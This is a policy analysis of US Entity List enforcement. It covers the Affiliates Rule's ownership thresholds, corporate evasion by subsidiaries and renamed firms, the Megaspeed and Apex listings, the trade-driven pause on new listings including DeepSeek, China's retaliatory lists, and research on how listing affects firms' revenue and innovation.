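Goods can also reach a listed company through the seller's subsidiaries. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) *News and Updates* page reports that Applied Materials, an American maker of chipmaking equipment, agreed in February 2026 to pay about $252 million. After one of its Chinese customers was added to the Entity List in 2020, the company shipped machines worth about $126 million to its Korean subsidiary for assembly and then on to that customer, without a license. The penalty was twice the value of the goods, the legal maximum. Cadence, which makes chip-design software, paid BIS $95 million in 2025 and admitted that employees of its Chinese subsidiary had knowingly passed technology to listed supercomputer developers.

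In both cases BIS could show what the sellers had done. Its task is much harder when a listed group's subsidiary buys openly and says the goods are for its own use.

### Inspur

Inspur Group, one of the world's largest server makers, is the clearest example of a listed company whose subsidiaries could lawfully buy American goods. BIS added the group to the Entity List in March 2023, accusing it of acquiring American goods for China's military modernization, but the listing did not cover its legally distinct subsidiaries. For two years, American companies could still sell ordinary goods to those subsidiaries without a license, as long as the goods were not for the parent.

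BIS listed six of the subsidiaries in March 2025, two years after listing their parent, Inspur. It had to propose each name, bring evidence about it and put it to a vote. Detection was not the main problem, since Inspur's ownership was not a secret. Until they were listed, subsidiaries buying for themselves broke no rule, so Tom's Hardware may give the wrong impression when it describes the listing as closing a loophole that had let them "dodge sanctions".

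### The Affiliates Rule

On 29 September 2025, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) tried to end this practice with the Affiliates Rule (*Expansion of End-User Controls to Cover Affiliates of Certain Listed Entities*, 2025). The rule automatically extends a listing to any foreign company in which listed parties own at least 50 percent, directly or through other companies. BIS argued that listed companies could get around the old standard by setting up new foreign companies, and that it kept having to publish new rules to name them.

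BIS took the 50 percent threshold from the Treasury, which has long applied it to specially designated nationals. Many exporters already check who owns their customers to comply with the Treasury's rule. BIS also applied the threshold to the Military End-User List, but not to the Unverified List, because a listed company's subsidiary may have done nothing to prevent officials from checking it.

The arithmetic has a few surprising results. BIS gives the example of two listed companies, A and B, that own parts of an unlisted company, C. A owns 35 percent and B owns 15 percent. The exporter adds the stakes:

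35 + 15 = 50

C is therefore restricted. A's entry requires a license for all items subject to the EAR, with a presumption of denial, while B's entry covers only items on the Commerce Control List, with case-by-case review. The stricter terms apply, so exporters must treat C as they would treat A. The result would be the same if B owned 35 percent and A owned 15, or even if B owned 49 percent and A owned 1.

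Now suppose that C owns 50 percent of another company, D. Multiplying the stakes gives A and B together a quarter of D:

0.50 × 0.50 = 0.25

But the calculation starts again at each level. Once C is restricted, its whole 50 percent stake in D counts as restricted, so D is restricted too. The same applies to any foreign company in which D owns half.

The same method leaves other companies unrestricted. Suppose that A owns 49 percent of company X and an unlisted founder owns the rest. X is below the threshold, so it is not restricted. If X owns all of company Y, X's stake does not count toward the threshold, and Y is not restricted either. Yet A's economic share of Y is almost twice the listed companies' share of D.

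| Company | Who owns it | Listed companies' economic share | Does the Affiliates Rule extend the listing to it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| C | A 35 percent, B 15 percent, others 50 percent | 50 percent | Yes |
| D | C 50 percent, others 50 percent | 25 percent | Yes |
| X | A 49 percent, founder 51 percent | 49 percent | No |
| Y | X 100 percent | 49 percent | No |

Exporters still have to consider A's stake in X, because BIS treats a significant minority stake, or directors who sit on both companies' boards, as a red flag that requires further checks. The End-User Review Committee can also list X by name if it has evidence about X. BIS asked the public whether to lower the 50 percent threshold.

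The Affiliates Rule extends restrictions only from owners to the companies they own. Listing a subsidiary does not restrict its parent or the parent's other subsidiaries, so BIS's listing of Apex would not restrict the rest of Alibaba even if the rule were in force.

Inspur Group has held only about a third of the shares in Inspur Electronic Information Industry, a server company traded in Shenzhen. The Affiliates Rule would therefore not have extended the group's 2023 Entity List designation to the company unless other parties on the Entity List held enough shares to reach the ownership threshold. BIS added the company to the list by name in March 2025.

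### A duty to find out who owns the customer

Before the Affiliates Rule, a careful exporter could search the government's Consolidated Screening List for the customer's name and then look for warning signs. BIS acknowledged that under the new rule the list would no longer be exhaustive, because it would not show unlisted affiliates. Exporters would have an "affirmative duty" to determine who owns the parties to a sale.

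Exporters would also bear the risk of misjudging a customer's ownership. BIS can hold an exporter strictly liable, so an honest mistake is no defense, though it may reduce the penalty. If an exporter knows that a listed company owns part of a customer but can't establish how much, it has to resolve the doubt, obtain a license or find a license exception that applies. BIS added this situation to its list of warning signs as Red Flag 29. A customer could therefore be refused a sale because it would not disclose its share register, even if a listed company owned only 5 percent of it.

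### In force for six weeks

The Affiliates Rule took effect on 29 September 2025. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) suspended it for a year from 10 November as part of that autumn's trade truce with China, and the bureau's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls* (2026) prolonged the suspension through 10 January 2027. If BIS does not act again, the rule will then apply to every existing entry at once, with no vote on any particular affiliate.

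The six weeks that the rule was in force are a poor test of its effects. BIS had issued a temporary general license that allowed certain sales to unlisted affiliates for 60 days, and the suspension came before the license expired, so some exporters could carry on much as before throughout.

Koren and Spicher estimated that the rule could cover 20,000 additional companies in China alone, while Rhodium Group had counted 1,412 Chinese entities on American sanctions and red-flag lists by July 2024. The two figures come from different methods and cover different lists, but the gap is wide enough to show that BIS could hardly have achieved the same coverage by naming companies.

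### Tenco

An ownership rule does not help when a listed company changes its name. Tenco, which BIS had listed over electronics for Iranian weapons, changed its name twice, and BIS had to amend its entry each time.

Suppliers still needed a license to sell to Tenco after it changed its name, because it was legally the same company. But sellers usually check customers by comparing their names and addresses with the list. A seller who searched the list for Tenco's new name before BIS amended the entry might have found no match, shipped the goods and broken the law without knowing it.

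Adding registration numbers to Entity List entries might do more than adding aliases to help exporters recognize renamed firms. A mainland Chinese company has an 18-character code that stays the same when its name changes, but the entries mostly give names, aliases and addresses. An exporter who had the code could check it against a customer's business license. A company could still dissolve and start again under a new code, though that takes more effort than changing its name.

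The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) deals with shared or uncertain identities mainly by listing addresses. In October 2025 it added three addresses along with 26 named parties. Under the Affiliates Rule, however, an unnamed company at a listed address does not pass the listing on to its subsidiaries. BIS reasoned that many such addresses belong to firms that provide registered offices for other businesses. A subsidiary located elsewhere may have nothing to do with the other tenants.

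| Arrangement | Rules now in force | With the Affiliates Rule |
|---|---|---|
| A branch in the same country as its listed parent | License needed | License needed |
| A foreign subsidiary, at least 50 percent owned, that buys for itself | No license needed because of the parent's listing | License needed |
| The same subsidiary buying for its listed parent | License needed | License needed |
| A company 49 percent owned by a listed party, buying for itself | No license needed because of the listing | No license needed, but the stake is a red flag |
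| A listed company under a new name | License needed, but name checks may miss it | The same |
| A front with hidden owners that buys for a listed company | License needed, but the seller may not know | The same |
| The unlisted parent of a listed company, buying for itself | No license needed because of the subsidiary's listing | The same |

### Megaspeed and Apex

The November 2026 listings involved a chain of companies in three countries and a business partner outside the chain. Megaspeed International, a Singapore data center company, was once a major customer of Nvidia. Liang reports that its parent is Swiftdata, also in Singapore. Megaspeed has three subsidiaries in Malaysia (MSFusion, Speedmatrix and another company called Megaspeed International) and one in Thailand. BIS listed all six companies in the chain by name.

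Apex, the seventh company, belongs to Alibaba. It was set up in Singapore in July 2023, and Cloud Intelligence, a Cayman Islands holding company, owns it directly. Apex is linked to Megaspeed by a contract. Corporate records show that on 18 June 2024 Speedmatrix pledged IT and network equipment, intellectual property and related rights to Apex as security for its obligations under an agreement between them. Radar Digital's *US adds Alibaba unit and Megaspeed to Entity List* (2026) reports billion-dollar prepayments linked to the rental of AI computing power.

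A customer that pays far in advance for computing power has good commercial reasons to want collateral in case the supplier fails to deliver. At the time, US export rules did not generally prevent a Chinese company from renting chips in Malaysia. But if the pledged equipment included advanced Nvidia servers and Speedmatrix defaulted, Apex might have been able to claim the machines themselves. That transfer to a company with a Chinese parent would have needed a license. A risk of diversion can therefore exist even when both sides keep to a lawful rental contract. It is not known whether BIS reasoned this way, and the pledge alone does not show that anyone planned to move a chip.

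BIS set out its reasons in Federal Register document 2026-23999. Bot Mutiny reports that BIS gave a single reason for all seven companies, a significant risk of diversion. In stating this reason, BIS did not mention the pledge or specify which company might pass chips to whom. BIS listed "7Road International" as an alias for both the Singapore and Thai companies, so an exporter who searches for that name should find them.

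In a joint statement of 16 November 2026, the Department of Commerce and Department of Justice (2026) said that Commerce had opened its investigation of Megaspeed in 2024 after noticing suspicious activity. In May 2025, investigators asked Nvidia for its records of sales to Megaspeed. In June, Nvidia put the company on its "no sell" list, and BIS agents, working with Singapore's police, inspected Megaspeed and interviewed its chief executive. The Justice Department then took the lead in a criminal investigation.

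The departments promised to act on "any criminal conduct that may have occurred", which is not an accusation that a crime took place. Public Trust Tracker's *Commerce Department's Megaspeed export-control inquiry and its transfer to the Justice Department* (2026) found no public charges or court filings as of 1 December.

BIS listed the companies a week after the statement. *US blacklists Alibaba-owned company in setback to AI ambitions* (The Business Times, 2026) reports that by then a scandal centered on Megaspeed had briefly cost Jensen Huang his job as Nvidia's chief executive. The publicity may have prompted the listing, since the main facts in the statement were at least 17 months old. BIS may instead have waited to protect the criminal case, and it added no names at all between October 2025 and late June 2026, which could also explain the delay. The usual argument for keeping a listing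 quiet is that the company would otherwise stock up, but that argument was much weaker once agents had visited Megaspeed's office.

Nvidia's "no sell" list binds only Nvidia. Other suppliers who checked the Entity List during those 17 months would not have found Megaspeed on it, though BIS may have warned some of them individually.

Under the Affiliates Rule, BIS could have listed Swiftdata alone and automatically covered five other companies, if Swiftdata owned at least half of Megaspeed and Megaspeed owned at least half of each subsidiary. The rule would also have covered any majority-owned company the group set up later. BIS would still have had to list Apex separately, because a contract and a pledge give neither party ownership of the other. The rule would not have shortened the delay, because it has no effect until BIS lists an owner.

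Alibaba could move Apex's business to another subsidiary, which the listing would not cover, even under the Affiliates Rule. Alibaba could not avoid the November 2026 computing rule this way, because that rule depends on where the ultimate parent has its headquarters.

BIS also depends on other governments to see what happens to the goods. Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, said, "We do not enforce America's export controls", according to IANS's *US curbs exports to Megaspeed, Alibaba unit* (2026). He added that Singapore facilitates American checks, investigates possible breaches of its own laws and does not want companies to use the country to get around US controls.

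BIS listed three companies under Malaysia, but Malaysia recognized only two of them, according to the Taiwanese news site 蕃新聞 (*美列7家實體清單、3家在馬來西亞，馬方只認2家*, 2026). The third may be PT Megaspeed International, because "PT" is the usual prefix for a limited company in Indonesia. If BIS listed it under the wrong country, an exporter could search the wrong company register.

### Can naming keep pace?

An entrepreneur can register a company in Singapore online, often within a day. BIS has to notice the new company, gather facts about it and win a majority vote. Suppose a listed group sets up a new buying company every six months, and BIS takes 24 months to list each one. At any time, the number of companies that can still buy is about:

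24 ÷ 6 = 4

If BIS works twice as fast, the number falls to two. It never reaches zero, because BIS takes some time to list each new company. With the Affiliates Rule in force, there would be no delay for an openly owned subsidiary. The group would then have to hide its ownership, which costs more and makes it easier for prosecutors to prove intent.

The model understates how much a listing hinders some buyers. A trader who wants a few boxes of electronic parts can easily start again under another name, while a company that wants thousands of AI servers needs a building, a large power supply and a manufacturer willing to sell to a stranger. Suppliers may also ask more questions the second time. Being named probably hurt Megaspeed's business more than Tenco's. Even so, Megaspeed had become a major Nvidia customer before anyone stopped it, and a listing cannot recover chips that a company already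 has.

Listing companies by name can keep pace with a few large, visible companies if BIS is willing to act quickly, but not with whole corporate groups. BIS took two years to list Inspur's openly owned subsidiaries, which suggests that more investigators would not be enough to fix this. An ownership rule seems the better tool for groups, but it would not solve the problem of front companies, which BIS can find only through investigation.

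### What an ownership rule costs

BIS forecast that the parts of the Affiliates Rule concerning the Entity List and the Military End-User List would add 205 license applications a year, a small number compared with the estimated 20,000 affected companies in China. Some of those companies presumably buy nothing American. Many exporters would also give up sales without applying when BIS was likely to refuse a license, and the forecast does not count those sales.

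Researching ownership is the larger burden. A company's register may be closed to outsiders, out of date or in a language the exporter can't read, and ownership changes. Commercial databases help, and BIS expects firms that already follow the Treasury's 50 percent rule to adapt easily. That expectation is reasonable for banks and large manufacturers, but less so for a small supplier of laboratory equipment that has never sold to anyone connected to a sanctioned party.

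In June 2026 the German manufacturer Bosch agreed to pay BIS about $36 million over shipments of sensors and automotive software, worth about $72 million, to Huawei and its listed affiliates, even though it had voluntarily disclosed the violations and cooperated. Bosch had missed a license requirement for customers that BIS had already named. An ownership rule would extend such requirements to customers that BIS has not named.

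Some companies would be restricted only because they have a listed owner. For example, a joint venture that makes hospital scanners might be half owned by a listed Chinese electronics group and half by a European company that runs it. The venture would need licenses for every American part, even though no one accuses it of anything. The committee must normally have "specific and articulable facts" about a company before restricting it, but for an affiliate, the shareholding would be enough.

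The justification is that an owner can tell its subsidiary to hand over goods, and BIS would rarely find out. This is persuasive for a wholly owned subsidiary but weaker for company C, since A and B may be rivals who never act together, and the holder of the other 50 percent may run the business. A shareholder with 49 percent often controls a company if thousands of small investors own the rest. The threshold measures ownership, which is only a rough guide to control. Congress used control as the test when it barred Pentagon contracts with firms that a 1260H company controls. That test is closer to the real concern, but an exporter would find it much harder to check than a percentage.

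An affected company could ask BIS to exclude it by modifying its owner's entry, and the committee could also exempt affiliates on its own initiative. Modifications need a unanimous vote, so a single department could keep the scanner maker restricted by voting no. BIS expected only 30 such requests a year for the Entity List.

BIS can also misjudge how companies are connected. When it took a Chinese company off the list in November 2025, it also removed six names it had treated as aliases of another company, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Export restrictions lifted for Chinese entities*. BIS removed the names partly because of information about how they related to that listed company. If BIS needed a review to settle those relationships, private exporters with no investigators will sometimes misjudge similar ones.

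BIS could remove much of the burden by publishing the affiliates it knows about. It would do the research once, instead of leaving thousands of exporters to repeat it, and a company listed by mistake could object. When BIS issued the Affiliates Rule, it said only that it "may" offer guidance on particular affiliates, as the Treasury does.

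## Listings as bargaining counters and causes of retaliation

The End-User Review Committee approved DeepSeek, the Chinese AI developer, for the Entity List in 2025, but BIS had still not published the listing in early December 2026. BIS often lists companies late because it has to find them first, but according to Reuters' *US holds off blacklisting China's DeepSeek, more than 100 firms*, the Trump administration held back DeepSeek and more than 100 other names to avoid escalating tensions with Beijing.

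A listing becomes a bargaining counter when a government adds, withholds or removes a name to get something unrelated to the company's conduct, such as lower tariffs or a supply of rare earth metals. A week after BIS listed Huawei in May 2019, Trump said publicly that he could imagine including the company in a trade deal.

Using a list as a bargaining counter weakens the incentive to comply. Suppose a trader can make $1 million by smuggling restricted chips but would lose $3 million if listed. If BIS detects half of these traders and lists every one it detects, the expected loss is $1.5 million, and smuggling is unprofitable. If BIS publishes only a fifth of those listings because of trade talks, the expected loss falls to $300,000, and smuggling becomes profitable. A company that is already listed also has less reason to reform if its removal depends on a tariff negotiation.

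Approving names without publishing them may make the list more useful as a threat. BIS uses up most of its leverage over a company once it lists it, but it could publish 100 approved names in a day. The threat is aimed at the Chinese government, and the companies can do little about it. It works only if Beijing knows about the names and believes that Washington would publish them. The number became public only in June 2026, and publication probably looks less likely the longer Washington waits.

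### DeepSeek's unpublished listing

The committee's evidence against DeepSeek is not public. The best guide to it is a senior State Department official's account to Reuters in June 2025. The official said that DeepSeek had supported China's military and intelligence operations, was named more than 150 times in procurement records of the Chinese army and defense industry, and had tried to use shell companies in Southeast Asia to get advanced American chips illegally. Nvidia replied that, according to its own review, DeepSeek had used lawfully acquired H800 chips.

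The procurement records are weaker evidence than they seem, because DeepSeek publishes its models' weights. Another supplier could sell an army hospital a server with a DeepSeek model installed, and DeepSeek's name would appear in the hospital's records even though DeepSeek had sold it nothing. The official also said that DeepSeek had provided services to military research institutes, which would be much stronger evidence, but the government has not published documents showing this. The claim about shell companies fits the regulation's example of conduct that risks violating the export rules. If the committee had specific facts behind either claim, it probably met its standard of "reasonable cause".

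OpenAI and Anthropic have also accused DeepSeek of extracting capabilities from their models. OpenAI first made the accusation publicly in January 2025, so the committee may have known of it when it voted. Anthropic did so in 2026, after the committee had approved the listing.

The other approved names include ChangXin Memory Technologies (CXMT), China's largest maker of memory chips. One source told Reuters that the committee had approved at least 75 Chinese entities for listing that work on advanced chips, chipmaking equipment or AI models. Several other Chinese companies were due for listing because they had supplied Russian drones recovered in Poland in September 2025. Officials had also identified dozens of firms that sold restricted Nvidia chips to Chinese universities, and BIS did not list them either.

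Stan notes that the committee normally approves an addition just before it is published. But Commerce publishes the rule, and the regulations do not seem to set a deadline. A department that wins the vote can therefore still fail to get the company listed. BIS did not directly answer Reuters' question about why it had stopped publishing additions, and said that it uses "many policy and enforcement tools" every day.

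DeepSeek has gained less from the delay in listing it than the publicity suggests. It already needs a license for advanced chips because it is based in China, and Congress has separately banned its AI from Pentagon systems. But it can still buy ordinary American servers and networking equipment without a license, and BIS would give case-by-case review to an application to sell it Nvidia H200 chips. It has also had well over a year's public warning, so it could have stocked up on anything a listing would cut off.

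### Thirteen months without an addition

The Bureau of Industry and Security made its last additions before the pause on 8 October 2025, with 19 entries in China, nine in Turkey and one in the United Arab Emirates. It appears to have added no one else until it listed Megaspeed, Apex and five other companies on 23 November 2026, 411 days later. From 2018 to 2024, BIS had added names every 35 days on average. At that pace it would have published about 12 rounds in the same period:

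411 ÷ 35 ≈ 11.7

The pause overlapped with a year of negotiations between Washington and Beijing.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 29 September 2025 | BIS issues the Affiliates Rule |
| 9 October 2025 | China announces broad new controls on exports of rare earths |
| 30 October 2025 | Trump and Xi Jinping agree a trade truce in Busan, South Korea |
| 10 November 2025 | BIS suspends the Affiliates Rule |
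| 13 February 2026 | The Pentagon posts a new 1260H list and withdraws it |
| May 2026 | Trump meets Xi in Beijing |
| 8 June 2026 | The Pentagon publishes the 1260H list again |
| 22 June 2026 | China restricts 56 American entities |
| 23 September 2026 | Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent announces that the truce will run to 10 January 2027 |
| 23 November 2026 | BIS lists Megaspeed, Apex and five other companies |

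Several people told Reuters that since late 2025 Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary who runs BIS, had avoided listing Chinese parties for fear of escalating tensions. Collins (2026), in *The US almost blacklisted DeepSeek for contributing to China’s military and intelligence*, ties the delay more closely to Trump's meeting with Xi.

The truce does not fully explain the pause. BIS also stopped adding companies in Turkey and the Emirates, although listing a Turkish firm that ships parts to Russia would have done little to upset Beijing. Additions had also slowed before the truce. According to Kharon, those of September 2025 were the first since March. Reuters describes a wider inability at BIS to issue new rules, such as the replacement for the Biden administration's AI chip rule, which BIS had not published more than a year after promising it. That inability may explain some of the pause,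 but it can't fully explain why BIS didn't list the companies the committee had already approved, since it only had to publish their names.

BIS kept punishing exporters who ignored older Entity List entries. Koren and Spicher count seven export enforcement actions in the first half of 2026, six of them over Entity List violations. But exporters received no warnings about new companies.

### Who held back Megaspeed

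The evidence that trade policy delayed Megaspeed's listing is stronger than it is for DeepSeek, because cabinet members argued about it in public. Bessent said on television in November that the Treasury, the Pentagon, the State Department and the US Trade Representative's office had for months favored listing Megaspeed, according to Reuters' *Bessent Blames Lutnick for Not Blacklisting Nvidia Partner Megaspeed* (2026). He blamed Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, saying that "Commerce had the pen". Curi and Caputo's *Inside Bessent's Situation Room confrontation with Lutnick over China chip security* (2026) reports that Bessent had also confronted Lutnick at the White House.

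If Bessent was right, three of the committee's voting departments were in favor, which would have been enough to add the name. It is not clear that the committee ever held a formal vote. Bessent also had reason to shift the blame, because he was leading the trade talks with China.

Trump then defended Lutnick, saying that he understood both sides and that Lutnick was simply being careful not to upset China, according to *US blacklists Megaspeed, targeting firm central to Nvidia crisis* (2026), a wire report republished by ChinaTechNews. This is unusually direct evidence that diplomacy, rather than a lack of facts about the company, kept it off the list.

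Domestic politics seems to have ended the delay. Lawmakers had used the scandal at Nvidia to demand action, and Senator Pete Ricketts proposed a bill requiring Commerce to decide within 30 days whether to list Megaspeed. When BIS acted, it listed companies in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand but none in China, although Apex belongs to Alibaba.

Some supporters of the listing were disappointed by its wording. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, pointed out that BIS had left out the footnote that extends many AI-related entries to foreign-made goods. He questioned whether the entry would stop Megaspeed from buying AI chips, most of which are made in Taiwan. BIS replied that its advanced computing rules already cover those chips wherever they are made. That seems right for advanced chips, but the footnote could have mattered for other foreign-made parts.

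### The 1260H list that lasted a few minutes

On 13 February 2026 the Pentagon posted a 1260H list that named Alibaba, Baidu, the carmaker BYD and the router maker TP-Link, then withdrew it minutes later without explanation. Bloomberg's *US Briefly Names Alibaba, Baidu as Firms Aiding China's Military* (2026) reports that the episode shook the companies' shares. Trump was then expected to visit China in April, and analysts said reposting the list before the trip would be a show of strength.

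The Pentagon instead waited until 8 June, after the Beijing summit, to publish the new list, which still included Alibaba, Baidu and BYD. The delay could reflect a White House wish to keep the list from spoiling the summit, or a clerical mistake followed by a long internal review. The Pentagon has not said which it was.

The Pentagon has less freedom than Commerce to delay a listing. According to the June 2026 Federal Register notice, section 1260H requires the Secretary to publish an updated list at least once a year until the end of 2030. The Pentagon nevertheless took 17 months to replace the list of January 2025. An administration can time a 1260H listing around a summit, but it would have difficulty holding a name back for years, whereas BIS can do so with an Entity List addition.

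### China's own lists

China has two main lists of its own. Its commerce ministry created the Unreliable Entity List in 2020. The other, the export control list, works more like the American Entity List. Chinese exporters may not send a listed company "dual-use" items, which have both civilian and military uses, and nobody in another country may pass such items to the company if they originated in China. A supplier can ask the ministry for approval in exceptional cases.

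On 22 June 2026, two weeks after the Pentagon's new list, the ministry put ten American companies on the export control list, including the drone makers Red Cat and Teal and the rare earth producers MP Materials and USA Rare Earth. The ministry's formal notice cited national security and non-proliferation. But a spokesperson said in a separate statement that the measure followed the "wrongful act" of adding Chinese firms to the American list, as Xinhua's *China adds 10 U.S. entities to export control list* (2026) reports. By the ministry's own account, then, it listed the companies at least partly in response to the Pentagon's action.

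On the same day, China's finance ministry barred government purchases of products made by 46 American entities, mostly defense contractors such as Lockheed Martin and their affiliates.

| Chinese measure | Targets | What it restricts | Position in November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unreliable Entity List, April 2025 | 11 American companies | Trade with China and new investment there | Suspended to 10 January 2027 |
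| Export control list, April 2025 | 16 American entities | Supply of Chinese dual-use items | Suspended to 10 January 2027 |
| Export control list, June 2026 | 10 American companies | Supply of Chinese dual-use items | Not part of the suspension |
| Procurement ban, June 2026 | 46 American entities | Sales to Chinese government buyers | Not part of the suspension |

China extended its suspension of Unreliable Entity List measures in November, as Washington prolonged its suspension of the Affiliates Rule (Ma, 2026, *China extends pause on US tariffs, unreliable entity list measures*). Trade with the 11 companies on the list still seems to be restricted during the suspension. Chinese firms may apply to deal with them, and officials will approve applications that meet the requirements (Global Times, 2026, *China extends suspension of measures on 11 US entities for two months*). Beijing can therefore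 tighten or loosen the restriction without changing the list.

China has mostly aimed these measures at military suppliers, and the AI companies among them make machines for armed forces. The 11 include Skydio, whose drones use AI to navigate, and HavocAI, which makes autonomous boats. The procurement ban covers Shield AI, which develops software that flies military aircraft, but the Chinese government was unlikely to buy from it anyway. Losing Chinese parts can do more damage. After China imposed separate sanctions on Skydio in October 2024, the company lost its battery supplier and had to limit customers to one battery per drone.

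None of these measures names OpenAI or Anthropic. A Chinese listing would have little direct effect on either company, because neither offers its models in mainland China.

Arnold & Porter's *China Imposes Export Control and Government Procurement Restrictions on Designated U.S. Companies* (2026) interprets the June measures as restrained. The Pentagon had named consumer technology and biotechnology companies, but Beijing mainly targeted defense companies, in a sector where the two countries already traded little. Beijing also designated two rare earth producers, a more pointed choice because they are trying to build a supply chain that doesn't depend on China.

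### Whether holding back was worth it

Supporters of restraint can point to the Affiliates Rule. Koren and Spicher write that it led to Chinese retaliation, and BIS suspended it within six weeks. American carmakers and arms manufacturers need Chinese rare earths, so a second round of retaliation could have been expensive.

The truce also gave the two governments time to discuss other issues. According to *US, China extend trade truce to Jan 10* (2026), Bessent said that China was keeping its promise to buy 25 million tonnes of American soybeans but falling short on other farm goods. He also discussed a formal dialogue on AI with Chinese leaders, including a channel for reporting serious AI incidents. Outsiders cannot tell whether any of this depended on keeping DeepSeek off the list.

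Chinese officials and scholars welcomed the restraint but did not accept that the listings had been justified. Hu Qimu, a professor at Huaqiao University, called the delay "a positive signal" in Global Times' *US reportedly moves to hold off blacklisting DeepSeek* (2026). He added that such lists had done little to slow China's technology and had pushed its companies to rely less on American suppliers. If he is right, Washington gave up little by waiting and Beijing gained little, which makes it harder to see why the delay should have stabilized anything. The foreign ministry urged the United States to stop "politicizing, instrumentalizing and weaponizing" trade. Trump's remark about Lutnick gives that complaint some support, but it does not show that the evidence against any particular company is bad, because a government can delay a well-founded listing for political reasons.

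The critics' main argument is about companies much less famous than DeepSeek. Philip Luck of the Center for Strategic and International Studies told Reuters that the lack of new listings was probably letting American technology reach adversaries. He compared the Entity List to whack-a-mole, in which the player has to keep hitting the moles. Kevin Kurland, a former Commerce official, said that trade policy was "overshadowing the use of a critical national security tool". One of Reuters' sources added that listing obscure firms matters more to American suppliers than listing famous ones, because suppliers may not know what the obscure firms do. For example, a supplier may not know that a small trading company in Shenzhen sells drone parts to Russia.

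The pause left a gap, since the committee had judged that more than 100 companies belonged on the list. The size of the gap is uncertain because no one has published an estimate of how many goods got through during the pause. BIS can also warn individual exporters privately, and it may have done so.

The strength of China's reaction also seems to have depended on what Washington did. The Affiliates Rule threatened the supplies of thousands of companies and caused a crisis. The June 2026 list named some of China's best-known companies but mainly limited Pentagon purchasing, and Beijing responded narrowly. Xi still came to Washington in September, and the two governments extended the truce. These are only two cases, but they suggest that BIS could have listed a few dozen small smugglers and drone suppliers without losing the truce. Listing CXMT and DeepSeek together would have been riskier.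 A pause that covered every company, including the Turkish ones, is hard to defend even on the administration's own reasoning.

Congress could limit the practice without ending it. Ricketts' bill concerned only Megaspeed, but Congress could apply the same 30-day deadline to every name the committee approves and let the President extend the deadline if he tells Congress why. He could still hold back a listing before a summit, but Congress would know about the delay.

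## What a listing costs the companies

Zhipu's revenue grew by 132 percent in 2025, the year BIS put it on the Entity List. But in a study of 149 Chinese companies on the list, revenue fell by an average of 58 percent after listing, compared with similar unlisted companies. Zhipu may be an exception, or the listing may have reduced its revenue even though it grew quickly. It's impossible to tell which from its accounts, because nobody knows how fast it would have grown without the listing.

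### What happens to the average listed company

Economists usually estimate what a listed company's revenue would have been without the listing by using a "difference-in-differences" comparison. Suppose a listed company's revenue falls from 100 million yuan to 90 million, while revenue at similar unlisted companies rises from 100 million to 120 million. The listed company would probably have reached 120 million, so the listing cost it about 30 million, three times the fall in its reported revenue. The method works only if the two groups would have grown similarly without the listing. Researchers can check whether they grew similarly before it, but not whether they would have continued to do so.

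*Effects of U.S. Export Controls on Chinese Firms* (2026) made this comparison for 2012 to 2024. Albertson, Howard and Sarzosa wrote it at MITRE, a nonprofit that does research for the US government. They started with 1,227 Chinese entries on the list and found enough financial data for 149. They compared these with companies in the same industries that BIS had not listed at the time, giving more weight to those that most resembled the listed ones.

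Besides the 58 percent fall in revenue, the paper found that cash fell by 51 percent, total assets by 36 percent and staff by 33 percent. The fall in revenue grew from 35 percent after one year to 82 percent after five, although the five-year figure covers only companies listed before 2020. Listed companies generally stayed in business, and their profit and solvency (the ability to cover debts) did not change significantly.

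The Entity List restricts what a company can buy, so it is odd that listed companies' sales fell so much. Albertson and colleagues suggest that the products got worse without American parts, that customers saw listed companies as risky, or that the companies could no longer make enough to fill their orders. Their data can't distinguish between these explanations.

The estimates could be too low, because the sample includes only companies with at least three years of accounts after their listing and so leaves out any that closed soon afterwards. They could also be too high, because a group can move its business from a listed company to a subsidiary that BIS hasn't named. The listed company's accounts would then show a collapse even if the group as a whole lost little. The paper acknowledges that its data can't show such transfers.

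The three-year requirement also excludes Zhipu, Sophgo and any other company that BIS listed in 2025 from the sample. The results are a reasonable starting guess for an AI developer, but they mostly describe companies that make physical goods.

### Whether listed companies innovate more

Researchers have found evidence that being cut off from American goods can push a company to invent substitutes, and also that it can deprive the company of the tools and partners it needs to invent anything.

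In the World Bank working paper *Technological Decoupling?* (2024), Cao, de Nicola and colleagues used a sample of about 28,000 Chinese companies that patented regularly between 2006 and 2021, and matched 182 listed companies to others with similar patent records. After a listing, companies filed fewer and lower-quality patents. The decline came entirely from companies that had previously worked with American inventors. The decline was smaller for companies that already had many patents.

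Joint work with Americans was common in AI, so that result suggests that a developer may lose more from broken research partnerships than from missing parts, even though the Entity List leaves most joint research legal. The study excludes research institutes, however, so it is only indirect evidence about BAAI.

Yu, Wang and Zhang (2022), in *Research on the Influence of Export Control on Chinese Enterprise Innovation*, also found a short-term decline among publicly traded companies from 2010 to 2017. They traced it to poorer imported inputs. State-owned companies and those that relied heavily on imports suffered most.

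But Zhang, Lee and Lou (2025), in *The Impact of U.S. Entity List on Enterprise Innovation in China*, found the opposite among companies traded on mainland Chinese exchanges from 2017 to 2022. Companies on the Entity List applied for more patents and spent more on research and development (R&D), especially where competition was intense. *U.S.–China trade conflicts and R&D investment* estimated that the R&D intensity of manufacturers on the list rose by 16.58 percent in the following year. It attributed the increase to government subsidies, changes in inventories and a greater willingness to take risks. Hayakawa and Yang (2025), in *Technology Sanction and Firm R&D*, compared matched companies from 2015 to 2022 and found no increase in R&D spending or intensity.

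Some of the disagreement comes from what the researchers measured. R&D intensity is usually R&D spending divided by revenue, so it can rise while a company does less research. A company with revenue of 100 million yuan that spends 10 million on R&D has an intensity of 10 percent. If a listing cuts its revenue to 65 million and it trims R&D to 8 million, intensity rises to 12.3 percent even though R&D spending has fallen by a fifth. Patent applications have a similar problem, since a company can file many of little value. Cao and colleagues allowed for this by counting how often later patents cited each one.

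The samples differ as well. Publicly traded companies can raise money more easily and may have better access to subsidies, so they can afford to replace American inputs. The study by Yu and colleagues ends in 2017, before BIS began listing Chinese companies in large numbers. According to Albertson and colleagues, BIS had never added more than 25 in a year until then, and has averaged 140 a year since.

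The unlisted companies used for comparison may also have changed their behavior. Cao and colleagues found that unlisted Chinese companies in the same technical fields patented slightly less after a listing. Liu, Ruan and Zheng, in *Export Restrictions and the Ripple Effect*, found that both listed companies and their industry peers patented more and spent more on R&D. Either way, the unlisted companies don't reliably show what would have happened without the listing.

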